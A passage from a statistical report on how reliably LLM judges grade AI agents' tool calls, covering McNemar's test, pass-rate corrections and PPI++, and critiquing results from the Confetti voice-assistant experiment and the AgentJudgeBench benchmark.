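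Noise in the human votes probably explains some of the low kappas, because only one visitor voted on each comparison. Among the 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear human preference, 25 verdicts from Haiku were enough to reproduce that preference reliably for 22 of them. Eight of the pairs needed at least 50 human votes. A judge with a low kappa can therefore still be useful for comparing systems, but a developer who wants to catch individual bad calls needs agreement on individual calls.

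### Paired verdicts and McNemar's test

When two raters assess the same calls, one may pass more than the other simply by luck. McNemar's test checks for this using only the calls on which they differ. Let b be the number that only the first rater passed and c the number that only the second passed. If neither rater is more lenient, b and c should be about equal. The test statistic, in the form that *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses, is:

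χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The same test can compare two judges' accuracy, with "right" and "wrong" in place of "pass" and "fail". *IRC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can identify what a personal recollection refers to, uses it to compare two prompts for GPT-4o, one with worked examples and one without. The model got 400 items right only with the examples and 120 right only without them. The statistic is 279² / 520, or about 150, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference between the prompts.

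For small counts there is an exact version, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses for a Yiddish language model. This version treats each disagreement as a coin toss and calculates how often a split at least as uneven would occur. It can be applied to 128 runs that both people and LLM judges marked in Jang, Woodside and colleagues' *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of phone agents. GPT-5.4 Mini wrongly passed 6 runs and wrongly failed 8, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 79% of the time. The larger GPT-5.4 was clearly stricter than the people. It wrongly passed 1 run and wrongly failed 27, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven less than once in a million tries.

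A non-significant result doesn't show that two raters agree. If each rater passes 200 calls that the other fails, they disagree on 400 calls, but the test finds no difference in leniency. The test also treats every call as independent. Confetti's 506 examples come from 109 conversations, so a test on them will probably make differences look somewhat more certain than they are.

### Correcting a pass rate

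A developer wants to know what share of calls is correct, but a judge's results show only the share it passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the share passed to estimate the share that is correct, with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

Let θ be the true share of correct calls. The calls that the judge passes are a mixture of correct calls and wrong calls that it missed:

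observed = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Grouping the terms that contain θ gives:

observed = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the corrected pass rate:

θ = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60 passes 85% of a system's calls. The corrected rate is (0.85 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82%. As a check, if 818 of 1,000 calls are correct, the judge passes 777 of them and 73 of the 182 wrong ones, for a total of 850, or 85%.

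In this example the correction is small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. The same judge would pass 67.5% of all calls if half were correct, and 95% if all were correct. It overrates any system that is right less than 89% of the time and underrates those that are right more often.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. Collot and colleagues show that the measured difference between two systems is the true difference multiplied by J. Here J is 0.55, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 5.5 points, and detecting it takes roughly three times as many calls. Mohammadi's paired discrimination is the same quantity, measured on matched pairs of faulty and clean runs. If a judge gives every call the same verdict, J is zero and the formula would divide by zero. No other correction would work either, because the verdicts contain no information about which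 calls are faulty.

The phone-agent judges show how much a judge's errors can distort the pass rate. The error counts that Jang and colleagues report imply that people passed 52 of the 128 runs (41%), which doesn't match the human pass rate of 35.2% they also give. GPT-5.4 Mini had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.92, and it passed 39% of the runs. GPT-5.4 had a specificity of 0.99 but a sensitivity of only 0.48, and it passed 20%, about half as many as people did.

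### When the correction fails

People have to label some calls to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and a random sample from a good system contains few wrong calls. In the worked example, 55 labelled calls would include about ten wrong ones. If the judge marks six of those ten as wrong, the estimated specificity is 0.60 and the corrected rate is 82%. If it marks only four as wrong, the corrected rate drops to 71%.

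Lee and colleagues derive a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. With 1,000 judged calls and 200 random human labels, the basic version of their formula puts the corrected rate in the example at 82%, plus or minus about 8 points. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of about 5 points, so the developer would do better without the judge. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for the correction to beat human labels alone. Near that threshold, it does so only when about half the answers are correct. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tried on Chatbot Arena data was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

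Newer methods use the labels more efficiently. Prediction-powered inference takes the pass rate in the human-labelled sample and adds the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled calls minus its pass rate on the labelled ones. PPI++ improves on this by adding only a fraction of that difference. The fraction shrinks as the judge gets worse, so a useless judge does little harm to the estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that PPI++ gave intervals 3 to 15 times shorter than the Rogan–Gladen formula. Lee and colleagues point out that the basic method is biased if the share of correct calls differs between the labelled sample and the calls being tested. Their formula allows for such a difference as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

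Those error rates may differ between systems. Suppose two systems are both right 80% of the time, but the second makes subtler mistakes, so the judge's specificity is 0.60 for the first and 0.30 for the second. The judge passes 84% of the first system's calls and 90% of the second's. If the developer corrects both figures using the judge's error rates on the first system, the results are 80% and 91%. The correction widens the apparent gap from 6 to 11 percentage points, even though the systems are equally accurate.

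*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this problem in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged their responses. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's responses but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen | Points |
|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 |
| Raw judge verdicts | −12.7 |
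| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (interval −64 to +53) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (interval +6 to +24) |

Only PPI++ gave the correct direction, but its interval did not contain the true value. On mathematics questions, where the two models were nearly tied, the correction with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, while PPI++ put it 0.9 points behind. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system before comparing them, and making weaker claims if J is low or differs between systems.

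In the iOSWorld data, how often a judge recognizes a successful run may also depend on which model produced it. GPT-5.4 Mini passed 44 of the 52 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6 but only 10 of the 15 by Gemini 3 Flash, a count calculated from the published rates. With only 15 Gemini runs, the difference could be due to chance. A developer comparing generators should still label some calls from each, especially if one tends to pick the wrong tool and another tends to send plausible but wrong values.

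### When people disagree about the right verdict

Sensitivity and specificity require each call to have a true label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when more than one verdict is reasonable. For example, some raters would find both "pass" and "fail" defensible for the generator that asked for dates before searching for a Portland hotel, but a form with only those two options makes them choose one. If people tend to resolve such cases one way and the judge the other, they will disagree even though neither has made a mistake.

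Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable. They tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge chosen with the usual agreement measures performed 34% worse than the one chosen with a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. Judging toxicity is more a matter of opinion than judging most tool calls, so the effect is probably smaller for tool calls.

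Human disagreement also limits what a judge's kappa can show. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a judge's kappa with a human expert was a modest 0.52 on one difficult classification, but two experts reached only 0.54 with each other.

Agreement between two LLM judges does not show that either is correct. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled the same 90 astronomy items, with a kappa of 0.17. Two leading models from different companies reached 0.60 on those items. Without a stable human standard, nobody could tell whether the models were right or shared the same biases. The study's remedy is to reduce the number of labels, write criteria that a rater can check, and measure agreement between people before scoring any judge.

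## The Confetti experiment with GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen3 as judges

Laskar and colleagues mainly study voice assistants, but their May 2026 paper includes a test of LLM judges on Confetti. Because Confetti has gold calls, they could show the same judge the same response with and without the gold call, and compare both verdicts with a conventional score.

The researchers first turned Confetti's requests into speech, using three text-to-speech systems with a female and a male voice each. They then gave a voice model the earlier conversation as text, the latest request as audio, and the list of tools. Two judges, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, marked each response 1 or 0. Both were leading proprietary models in 2025. The responses they judged came from Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live, Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5.

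Each item in this test is a user turn. Confetti has 506 gold calls across 313 user turns, of which 220 need one call and 93 need two or more. The published percentages are consistent with 313 responses per model for each of two voices and 301 to 303 for each of the other four, or 1,833 per model across all six voices. Faulty recordings can explain few of the errors, since two experts found 97.7% of a sample of clean clips faithful to the original request.

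### Scores and rankings

The table shows average scores over the six voices, in percent.

| Measure | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | Qwen3-Omni | GPT-Realtime-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft accuracy | 70.4 | 60.4 | 59.2 |
| Both judges, with gold call | 80.4 | 77.4 | 69.6 |
| Both judges, without gold call | 85.1 | 83.6 | 76.6 |
| GPT-5, with gold call | 78.8 | 77.1 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5, without gold call | 81.1 | 83.4 | 76.3 |
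| Gemini-2.5-Pro, with gold call | 82.0 | 77.7 | 68.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, without gold call | 89.2 | 83.8 | 76.8 |

The two-judge average puts the models in the same order as soft accuracy, with or without the gold call, and Laskar and colleagues conclude that the rankings are broadly stable. This is a mild test, because three models have only six possible orders, and the result depends on averaging the judges. Without the gold call, GPT-5's scores alone put Qwen3-Omni ahead of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live with five of the six voices and level with it on the sixth. The average keeps the original order only because Gemini-2.5-Pro scored the Gemini model much higher than GPT-5 did. A developer with no gold calls and only GPT-5 as a judge would have picked a different model.

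The gaps between the models changed considerably, even where their order did not. On soft accuracy, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live leads Qwen3-Omni by 10 points, and Qwen3-Omni is about level with GPT-Realtime-1.5. On the judges' average without the gold call, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live and Qwen3-Omni are 1.5 points apart, and GPT-Realtime-1.5 is 7 points behind them.

Hiding the gold call raised the pass rate in 35 of the 36 combinations of judge, model and voice. Averaged over the voices, the rise was between 2 and 8 points. Laskar and colleagues applied McNemar's test to the paired verdicts and found the rise significant (p < 0.001) for both judges on GPT-Realtime-1.5 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live. The two judges also differed significantly on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live, both with and without the gold call.

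Qwen3-Omni is missing from the list of significant effects, but the published pass rates suggest that it belongs there. Its scores rose by about 6 points with either judge. The test almost certainly pooled the six voices, because GPT-5 passed only 42 more of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live's responses without the gold call over all six, and at most 14 more with any one of them. Over all six voices, GPT-5 passed 115 more of Qwen3-Omni's responses without the gold call than with it. Given the pass rates, at most 725 verdicts can have changed, counting both directions, so the test statistic is at least 114² / 725, or about 18, which is above the 10.8 needed for p < 0.001.

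The pooled responses are not independent, however, because the same request appears up to six times, once for each voice. The true p-values are therefore larger than the published ones, though the direction of the effect is hardly in doubt.

Laskar and colleagues suggest that a judge that sees the gold call penalises small departures from it, even when the response would work. But judges might also pass more responses without the gold call because they miss real errors, and the pass rates alone fit both explanations.

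### A prompt about tools, with nothing about arguments

Even with the gold call in the prompt, the judges' scores exceeded soft accuracy by 10 points for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live and GPT-Realtime-1.5, and by 17 points for Qwen3-Omni. Part of the gap arises because soft accuracy gives only partial credit for near matches in text. It also multiplies the scores in a chain, which lowers the result for many of the 93 turns that need several calls.

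The judge's instructions probably matter more. In the prompt that Laskar and colleagues published for the reference-free setting, a response is accurate if the agent identified the right tool, or if it recognised that no tool was relevant and made no call. The criteria don't cover argument values, missing arguments or the number of calls. If the judge applies them literally, a hotel search with `location="Poland"` passes, because hotel search is the right tool.

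A careful judge might still fail that call, since the prompt begins with the broader question of whether the response is accurate for the customer's concern. But nothing in the prompt directs the judge to the arguments. The judge also has to return only a 1 or 0, so nobody can check afterwards whether it considered the arguments.

The voice models' errors give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Among the responses that were right in text but wrong in audio, 54% to 62%, depending on the model, had the right tool but wrong, missing or invalid arguments. That is about 140 to 180 responses per model, or 8% to 10% of all responses, excluding requests that the model also got wrong in text. A judge that ignored arguments would pass all of these, which could account for much of a 10-point gap, although soft accuracy also gives some of them partial credit.

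It is less clear why Qwen3-Omni gained the most, but it may be because it calls tools readily. On When2Call, it recognised 92.7% of the cases that needed a tool call, against 85.2% for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 74.1% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live. Qwen3-Omni recognised only 43.9% of the cases that did not need one, but Confetti has no such cases, so calling tools too often does not lower a model's score there. On When2Call overall, GPT-Realtime-1.5 came first of the three and Qwen3-Omni last.

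All 313 turns have at least one gold call, which also creates a mismatch between the prompt and the labels. A judge that passes a response because it thinks the agent was right to make no call will contradict the label every time. In both examples that Laskar and colleagues print, the agent made no call.

### Kingston and Portland

In one example, a user asks for information about the capital of Jamaica. The model replies that it is Kingston and adds an accurate description of the city. The gold call was a lookup:

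```
RAG_query(query="capital of Jamaica")
```

Both judges marked the response incorrect when the prompt included the gold call and correct when it did not. Laskar and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the higher reference-free scores. They say they found the same pattern in some other cases but do not give a count.

In the other example, the model answered the Portland request with a question. This response was also marked incorrect when the gold call was shown. Without the gold call, GPT-5 still marked it incorrect, but Gemini-2.5-Pro marked it correct. The human raters preferred Gemini's verdict.

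The labels are right in both cases under the voice models' instructions, which were to return a tool call if a tool was appropriate and to answer in plain text otherwise. A lookup tool was available for the Jamaica question, and the Portland request already contained the city. The judge's criteria lead to the same result, since a suitable tool existed in each case and the agent did not call it. GPT-5's verdict on Portland follows those criteria, but the passes for the Kingston answer and the Portland question do not.

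From the user's point of view, there is a good case for agreeing with the judges that passed these responses. The user learned what the capital of Jamaica is, and the question about the hotel stay was sensible. Alkhouli and colleagues acknowledge that several conversations can reach the same goal. The gold call for Portland reflects one annotator's choice to search straight away, and another annotator might have asked about dates first.

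The right standard depends on the product. A company may want every factual answer to come from its own documents, because a model that correctly recalls Jamaica's capital may still get the company's refund deadline wrong. That company would count the Kingston answer as an error even though it is true. The judges would probably have failed the answer if the prompt had included the sentence "The agent must look up factual information before answering."

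In other cases the label is wrong. Laskar and colleagues kept Confetti's original annotations, and Agarwal and colleagues later published examples of the gold calls they had to correct. One user asked for a savings account balance, but the gold call used the checking account number. Another wanted an appointment at 4:20 PM Eastern time, which is 20:20 UTC, but the gold call booked 09:20 UTC. A judge that relied on these labels would mark a correct response as wrong.

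Errors like these probably explain only a small part of the rise in scores when the gold call was hidden. Of the 71 corrections, 14 concerned a wrong function, and those 14 make up under 3% of Confetti's calls. If the judges scored mainly on the choice of tool, as their published criteria suggest, most of the other faulty labels would have had little effect on the scores.

Alkhouli and colleagues ran their own check for invented values, in which GPT-4o-mini accepted only 83.1% of the argument values in the gold calls. That figure understates the quality of the labels, because the check counted any value not explicitly mentioned in the conversation as invented. For example, an airport code failed if the user had named only the city.

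Gold labels in other datasets can be much worse. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports an audit of one benchmark in which 360 of 945 gold sequences (38%) contradicted the request the agent saw. In many of them, the program that generated the tasks drew a product number or date at random for the request, then drew a new one for the gold call. With such labels, a judge's disagreement with the gold call would be weak evidence about the judge's accuracy.

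### Two experts and 200 disputed verdicts

To find out whether people favoured either judge, Laskar and colleagues sampled 200 cases in which GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro had given opposite verdicts. Two experts in language processing chose the verdict they preferred. They sided with Gemini in 52% of the cases and with GPT-5 in 48%, or 104 against 96. The 95% interval for Gemini's share is:

0.52 ± 1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 200) = 0.52 ± 0.07

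The true share could therefore be anywhere from about 45% to 59%. Laskar and colleagues conclude that people have no clear preference between the two judges. The result is compatible with that, but also with a moderate preference for Gemini. They would have needed about 780 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a true split of 55 to 45.

The larger limitation is that the sample contains only disputed cases. Verdicts are 1 or 0, so in each case one judge passed the response and the other failed it, and an expert who rejects one verdict accepts the other. The two judges' shares therefore add up to 100%, however good or bad the judges are.

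The 52 to 48 split in Gemini's favor on the disputed cases reveals little about how often people agree with either judge overall. Suppose, for illustration, that the judges disagree on 10% of all responses and people accept 95% of their shared verdicts. People would then agree with Gemini on 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.52, or 90.7%, of all responses, and with GPT-5 on 90.3%. If people accepted only 70% of the shared verdicts, the same split would give 68.2% and 67.8%.

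To tell these situations apart, the experts would have had to mark a random sample of all responses, including those on which the judges agreed. The sample they did mark could not have included the reference-free verdicts on the Kingston answer, because both judges passed it. Laskar and colleagues call their protocol "validated against human preferences" in the abstract, which is a stronger claim than this comparison can support.

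The raters were also co-authors of the paper. They had no obvious stake in which judge won, so this matters little for the 52–48 result. It would matter more in a study of whether judges agree with people in general, because co-authors are likely to have discussed what counts as a correct call. Laskar and colleagues do not report how often the two experts agreed with each other. Even if they agreed often, their labels could be consistent but wrong. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* makes this point about the agreement among its own three annotators, who saw the same reference descriptions as the judges.

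The Portland case suggests that the experts judged whether a response was sensible, while the prompt's criteria were about the choice of tool. If so, some of the 200 preferences reflect a different standard from the one the judges received.

### The Qwen3 judges

Laskar and colleagues also tested open-weight judges, for organisations that cannot send customer data to an outside provider. They ran Qwen3 models of several sizes on Confetti and compared their verdicts with those of GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. Qwen3 judges with at least 8 billion parameters agreed with the proprietary judges on about 80% of the responses, and the 32-billion-parameter model agreed on more than 85%.

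These figures are raw agreement, reported without kappa, and the proprietary judges passed most responses. Without the gold call, Gemini-2.5-Pro passed 83% on average over the three voice models, and GPT-5 passed 80%. A judge that passed every response would therefore have agreed with Gemini on 83% of them and with GPT-5 on 80%. If the Qwen3 judges were compared against these verdicts, the 8B model did no better than a judge that passed every response.

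Kappa can be estimated by assuming a pass rate. As an illustration, suppose that the Qwen3 judge and the proprietary judge both pass 83% of the responses. Chance agreement is then 0.83² + 0.17², or about 0.72, and 80% raw agreement gives:

κ = (0.80 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718) = 0.29

At 85% raw agreement, kappa is 0.47. The five-point difference between the 8B and the 32B model would then be a considerable improvement, larger than it appears from the raw figures.

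The estimate is sensitive to this assumption. If the smaller judge were more lenient and passed 95% of the responses, 80% agreement would correspond to a kappa of only 0.01.

It also depends on whether the judges saw the gold call, which Laskar and colleagues leave unclear. The open-weight judges are meant for companies without gold calls, so the reference-free setting would be the natural choice. But the caption of their chart describes the comparison as one against "proprietary reference judgments", which could mean either verdicts given with the gold call in view or the verdicts used as the standard. When they saw the gold call, the two proprietary judges passed about 76% of the responses on average, which changes the illustration as follows.

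| | Without gold call | With gold call |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed pass rate of both judges | 83% | 76% |
| Raw agreement of a constant judge | 83% | 76% |
| Kappa if raw agreement is 80% | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Kappa if raw agreement is 85% | 0.47 | 0.59 |

If the published figures come from the setting with the gold call, the Qwen3 judges did better than a constant judge, but a company without gold calls could not expect the same agreement. If they come from the reference-free setting, they apply to such a company, but the agreement beyond chance is weaker. Four counts for each pair of judges would settle which is true: the responses both passed, those both failed, and those each passed alone.

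## What changes when the gold call is hidden

The Confetti pass rates could not show whether hiding the gold call made the judges miss errors. AgentJudgeBench, which Verma and colleagues released in August 2026, provides better evidence because a fixed program also scores every output. They had six judges mark the same outputs with and without seeing the gold calls, and measured how far each judge's marks were from the program's.

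### How the benchmark works

The benchmark has 3,808 synthetic tasks from 15 business domains, such as IT support and energy grids. Each task offers 8 to 19 tools, and the gold record contains 2 to 5 calls. Some tasks are simple chains. In others, one step feeds several parallel steps, or several steps feed a final one.

Every task has an easy, a medium and a hard version, with the same tools and gold calls but an increasingly vague request. To check the rewriting, Verma and colleagues gave three language models all three versions of 198 tasks. All three models rated the hard version harder than the medium one in 94% of cases, but the medium version harder than the easy one in only 58%. In 23% of cases, at least one model, usually GPT-5.4, judged that the hard request no longer led to the same gold calls. Some apparent errors on hard tasks may therefore be reasonable responses to a vague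 request.

The five generators are SmolLM3-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5.4. The number before "B" is the model's parameter count in billions. Three judges are open-weight models (QwQ-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B) and three are proprietary (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.4). Verma and colleagues removed empty or unreadable outputs, leaving 53,608 outputs and 321,648 pairs of verdicts across the six judges.

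### Four scores and a match score

The program and the judges mark each output on the same four points. The program calculates its scores as follows.

| Score | Program's rule |
|---|---|
| Tool selection | 1 − (missing tools + extra tools) / gold tools, but never below 0 |
| Parameter structure | Average over the generator's calls: 1 if the argument names equal the gold ones, 0.5 if there are only extra names, 0 if a name is missing or the tool is not in the gold record |
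| Sequence | Share of positions in the gold record where the generator called the same tool |
| Coverage | Share of gold tools that the generator called |

None of these rules covers argument values, and the judges are told in their prompt not to evaluate them. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how well judges catch wrong values.

The judge can give only 0, 0.5 or 1 on each point, while the program can give fractions in between. If p is the program's score and j is the judge's, then:

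match on one point = 1 − |p − j|

The match score, which Verma and colleagues call alignment, is the average over the four points. It measures closeness to the program's scores, which is not quite the same as correctness, although a human annotator accepted 92.7% of those scores in a check of 120 records.

### Two swapped calls

One published record shows the difference. A user who usually makes about five purchases a day and spends around $312.50 daily wants to know how abnormal a $184.73 morning purchase looks. In the gold record, one call checks the timing, a second checks the amount, and a third combines both results into an anomaly score.

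Llama-3.3-70B called the right three tools but checked the amount before the timing. Neither check needs the other's result, so the order makes no difference. But the program compares the calls in order, and only the third was in the same position as in the gold record.

| Score | Program | QwQ-32B | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool selection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parameter structure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sequence | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
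| Coverage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 |

QwQ-32B gave full marks whether or not it saw the gold calls, sensibly reasoning that the separate checks came before the combined score. The program's match score was 83.3%. Verma and colleagues accept that both readings of "sequence" are defensible. For someone who wants to know whether the calls would work, QwQ-32B's reading is better, and the program was wrong to deduct 16.7 points.

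The program's rule also penalizes omissions heavily. If the generator had left out the timing check and made the other two calls in the right order, both would have moved up one place, and the sequence score would have been 0. If it had left out the last call instead, the score would have been 0.67.

### Harder tasks and the "77–82%" ceiling

Match scores fall as the requests get vaguer, for every combination of judge and generator. When the judge has the gold calls, the average over all 30 combinations falls from 88.9% on easy tasks to 80.9% on hard ones. Without the gold calls, it falls about 1.5 times as much, from 90.5% to 78.6%. But on easy and medium tasks, the judges were slightly closer to the program when they didn't have the gold calls.

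Verma and colleagues also report that on hard tasks without gold calls, all six judges fall between 77% and 82%, whatever their size. They call this a structural ceiling that a more capable judge cannot overcome, and say it holds for four of the five generators.

The full results do not support this range. Of the 30 match scores for hard tasks without gold calls, 15 lie between 77% and 82%. All six judges' scores are within the range for only two generators, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4. For Llama-3.1-8B, three scores are within it and three are outside. All six are above it for Llama-3.3-70B and below it for SmolLM3-3B.

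The judges' match scores are close to each other, however. For any one generator, the best and worst judges differ by 0.6 to 4.3 points, while the average for the six judges ranges from 70.6% on SmolLM3-3B's outputs to 84.2% on Llama-3.3-70B's. So the match score depends much more on the generator than on the judge. Averaged over the five generators, each judge's score is between 77.9% and 79.7%, which may be where the idea of a common ceiling came from.

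### The match score of a constant judge

A constant judge that gives every output 1 on all four points has a match of 1 − |p − 1| on each point, where p is the program's score on that point. Because p is never above 1, this equals p. The judge's match score is therefore the average of the program's four scores, which is how Verma and colleagues define the generator's accuracy.

Verma and colleagues don't report this baseline. They say only that an independent judge would score 50% in expectation, which is far too low a baseline when most outputs are largely correct. The comparison below, in percent, was calculated for this report from their published accuracies and match scores for hard tasks.

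| Generator | Constant judge | Six judges without gold calls | Lowest and highest judge without gold calls | Six judges with gold calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5 | 70.6 | 69.0–73.3 | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4 | 77.2 | 75.9–79.0 | 81.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | 79.5 | 78.4–81.2 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0 | 81.4 | 81.1–81.7 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.5 | 84.2 | 83.3–84.6 | 84.6 |

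When judging tool calls generated by Llama-3.3-70B, six language models that read every request did no better than a constant judge that passes every call. The constant judge beat all six on easy and medium tasks. Even when the judges could see the gold calls, only QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B clearly beat it on hard tasks, by about three points.

The judges beat the constant judge by more than six points on GPT-5.4's outputs without seeing any gold calls, so they must have been finding real differences. One possible reason is that GPT-5.4 more often left out a step, which a judge can notice from the request. Verma and colleagues don't break down GPT-5.4's errors in enough detail to check this.

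Comparison with the constant judge also explains much of the effect of difficulty. Its average score over the five generators falls by 13 points from easy to hard tasks, only because the generators make more mistakes. The real judges' scores fall by 12 points without the gold calls and by 8 with them. A steep fall is expected if judges mostly give full marks.

This comparison works only if the accuracies and the match scores describe the same outputs. Verma and colleagues don't state this, but there is good indirect evidence for it. The judges saw only 3,271 of Qwen3-32B's 3,808 easy outputs (86%) because the rest were empty or unreadable. The program gives an empty list of calls a score of 0.25. If the accuracy figure had included the failed outputs at that score, it could not have been higher than 89.4%, even if every other output were perfect. The published figure is 93.7%, so it must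 leave out failed outputs too.

The accuracies appear to average the six types of task equally, while the match scores average over all records. Verma and colleagues say that switching between these two methods can shift a figure by up to 1.5 points, so the result for Llama-3.3-70B is best read as a tie. The gaps for GPT-5.4 and SmolLM3-3B are too large for weighting to explain.

The same caution applies to differences between task types. Judges given the gold calls scored about 93% on tasks where one step feeds several parallel ones, and about 83% on those where several steps feed one. Verma and colleagues suggest that parallel steps are easier to verify one at a time. But the generators may have got the first type right more often, which would raise the match score of any lenient judge.

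### Why a lenient judge scores well

The match score gives a judge little reason to report an error it is unsure of. For example, a judge might suspect that one of a record's three gold calls is missing. If the judge is right, the program's coverage score is 0.67, and lowering the mark from 1 to 0.5 raises the match on that point from 0.67 to 0.83, a gain of 0.17. If the judge is wrong, the same change lowers the match from 1 to 0.5. Lowering the mark therefore raises the expected match only if the suspicion is more than 75% likely to be right.

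The prompt also encourages high marks. It instructs the judge to start from 1 on every point and to "Prefer 1.0 unless a clear structural violation exists". Without the gold calls, the judge must also accept any tool that plausibly helps. Judges that follow these instructions will give marks similar to the constant judge's and to each other's. The judges gave identical marks 92.6% of the time without the gold calls and 79.1% with them.

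Verma and colleagues tested the effect of changing the default from 1 to 0.5 for hard tasks without gold calls. The average score across the six judges rose by at most one point for GPT-5.4, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, but by 4.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 5.6 points for SmolLM3-3B. For SmolLM3-3B, changing the default affected the score more than replacing the worst judge with the best.

They conclude that task difficulty limits how well judges can do on outputs from capable generators, and that the prompt matters mainly for weak generators. The first claim needs a caveat, because a judge that marked all of Llama-3.3-70B's outputs on hard tasks correct would already score 84.5%. That leaves limited room for a prompt to help by changing a judge's default mark. The results therefore don't clearly show whether the prompt makes little difference because judges have reached their limit or because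 most of the outputs are correct.

Judges can be lenient without being told to. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on general text responses and found that without a reference, their ratings clustered near the top of the scale, because most responses seem good in isolation. The generous default in AgentJudgeBench probably adds to this existing leniency.

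The two versions of the prompt also differ in their instructions, although Verma and colleagues describe them as identical apart from the gold calls. In the version with gold calls, the judge must treat the program as the ground truth and check that all required tools are present. In the version without them, it must assess whether the chosen tools are relevant. Some of the difference attributed to the gold calls may come from these instructions.

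### When showing the gold call makes a judge worse

QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B matched the program better at every difficulty when they were given the gold calls, as one would expect, since the program uses them too. But Verma and colleagues report that, averaged across all difficulties, the gold calls lowered the match score of Gemini-2.5-Pro by 3.9 points and of GPT-5.4 by 1.5 points. Those averages appear to leave out the outputs that GPT-5.4 generated. The next table includes them and shows the change in points when the judge is given the gold calls.

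| Judge | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | +1.7 | +2.4 | +4.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +1.0 | +2.0 | +4.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −3.1 | −1.3 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.9 | −0.4 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.5 | −2.2 | +1.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | −5.6 | −4.5 | −0.7 |

Showing judges the gold calls did harm mainly on the easier tasks. On hard tasks, five of the six judges, including GPT-5.4, did better with the gold calls.

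Most of the drop is in the sequence score. With the gold calls, Gemini-2.5-Pro's match on sequence was 64% and GPT-OSS-20B's was 86%. Without them, the six judges were within three points of each other on each of the four scores.

Verma and colleagues attribute the losses to over-anchoring, meaning that the judge relies on the gold calls instead of reasoning independently. In one of their examples, a user has spent $4,800 on cloud services in 15 days, against a normal $250 a day, and asks whether the remaining 10 days will break an $8,000 budget. The generator planned two calls, but one needed a predicted trend that neither the user nor an earlier call had supplied. Gemini-2.5-Pro flagged this problem when it had no gold calls and scored the sequence 0. When it was given the gold calls, it judged that the two calls were independent and could run in any order, and scored the sequence 1.

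The sequence match score was 0.67 without the gold calls and 0.33 when the program computed it with them. (Verma and colleagues say the gold record had two calls, but a score of 0.33 is possible only with three.) The example is useful because the judge overlooked an error that was visible in the prompt. But the program didn't detect the missing input either, because it only compared tool names by position.

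Such cases probably do not explain the overall drop. Verma and colleagues found 1,322 of them among Gemini-2.5-Pro's verdicts on hard tasks by selecting records where the gold calls had led to a mark that was too high. Their search could not have found marks that were too low, which must have been the larger problem on easy tasks. On Llama-3.3-70B's easy outputs, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 90.5% with the gold calls, a loss of 9.5 points. The program gave those outputs 96.1% on average, so marks that were too high can account for at most 3.9 of those points, and marks that were too low must account for at least 5.6.

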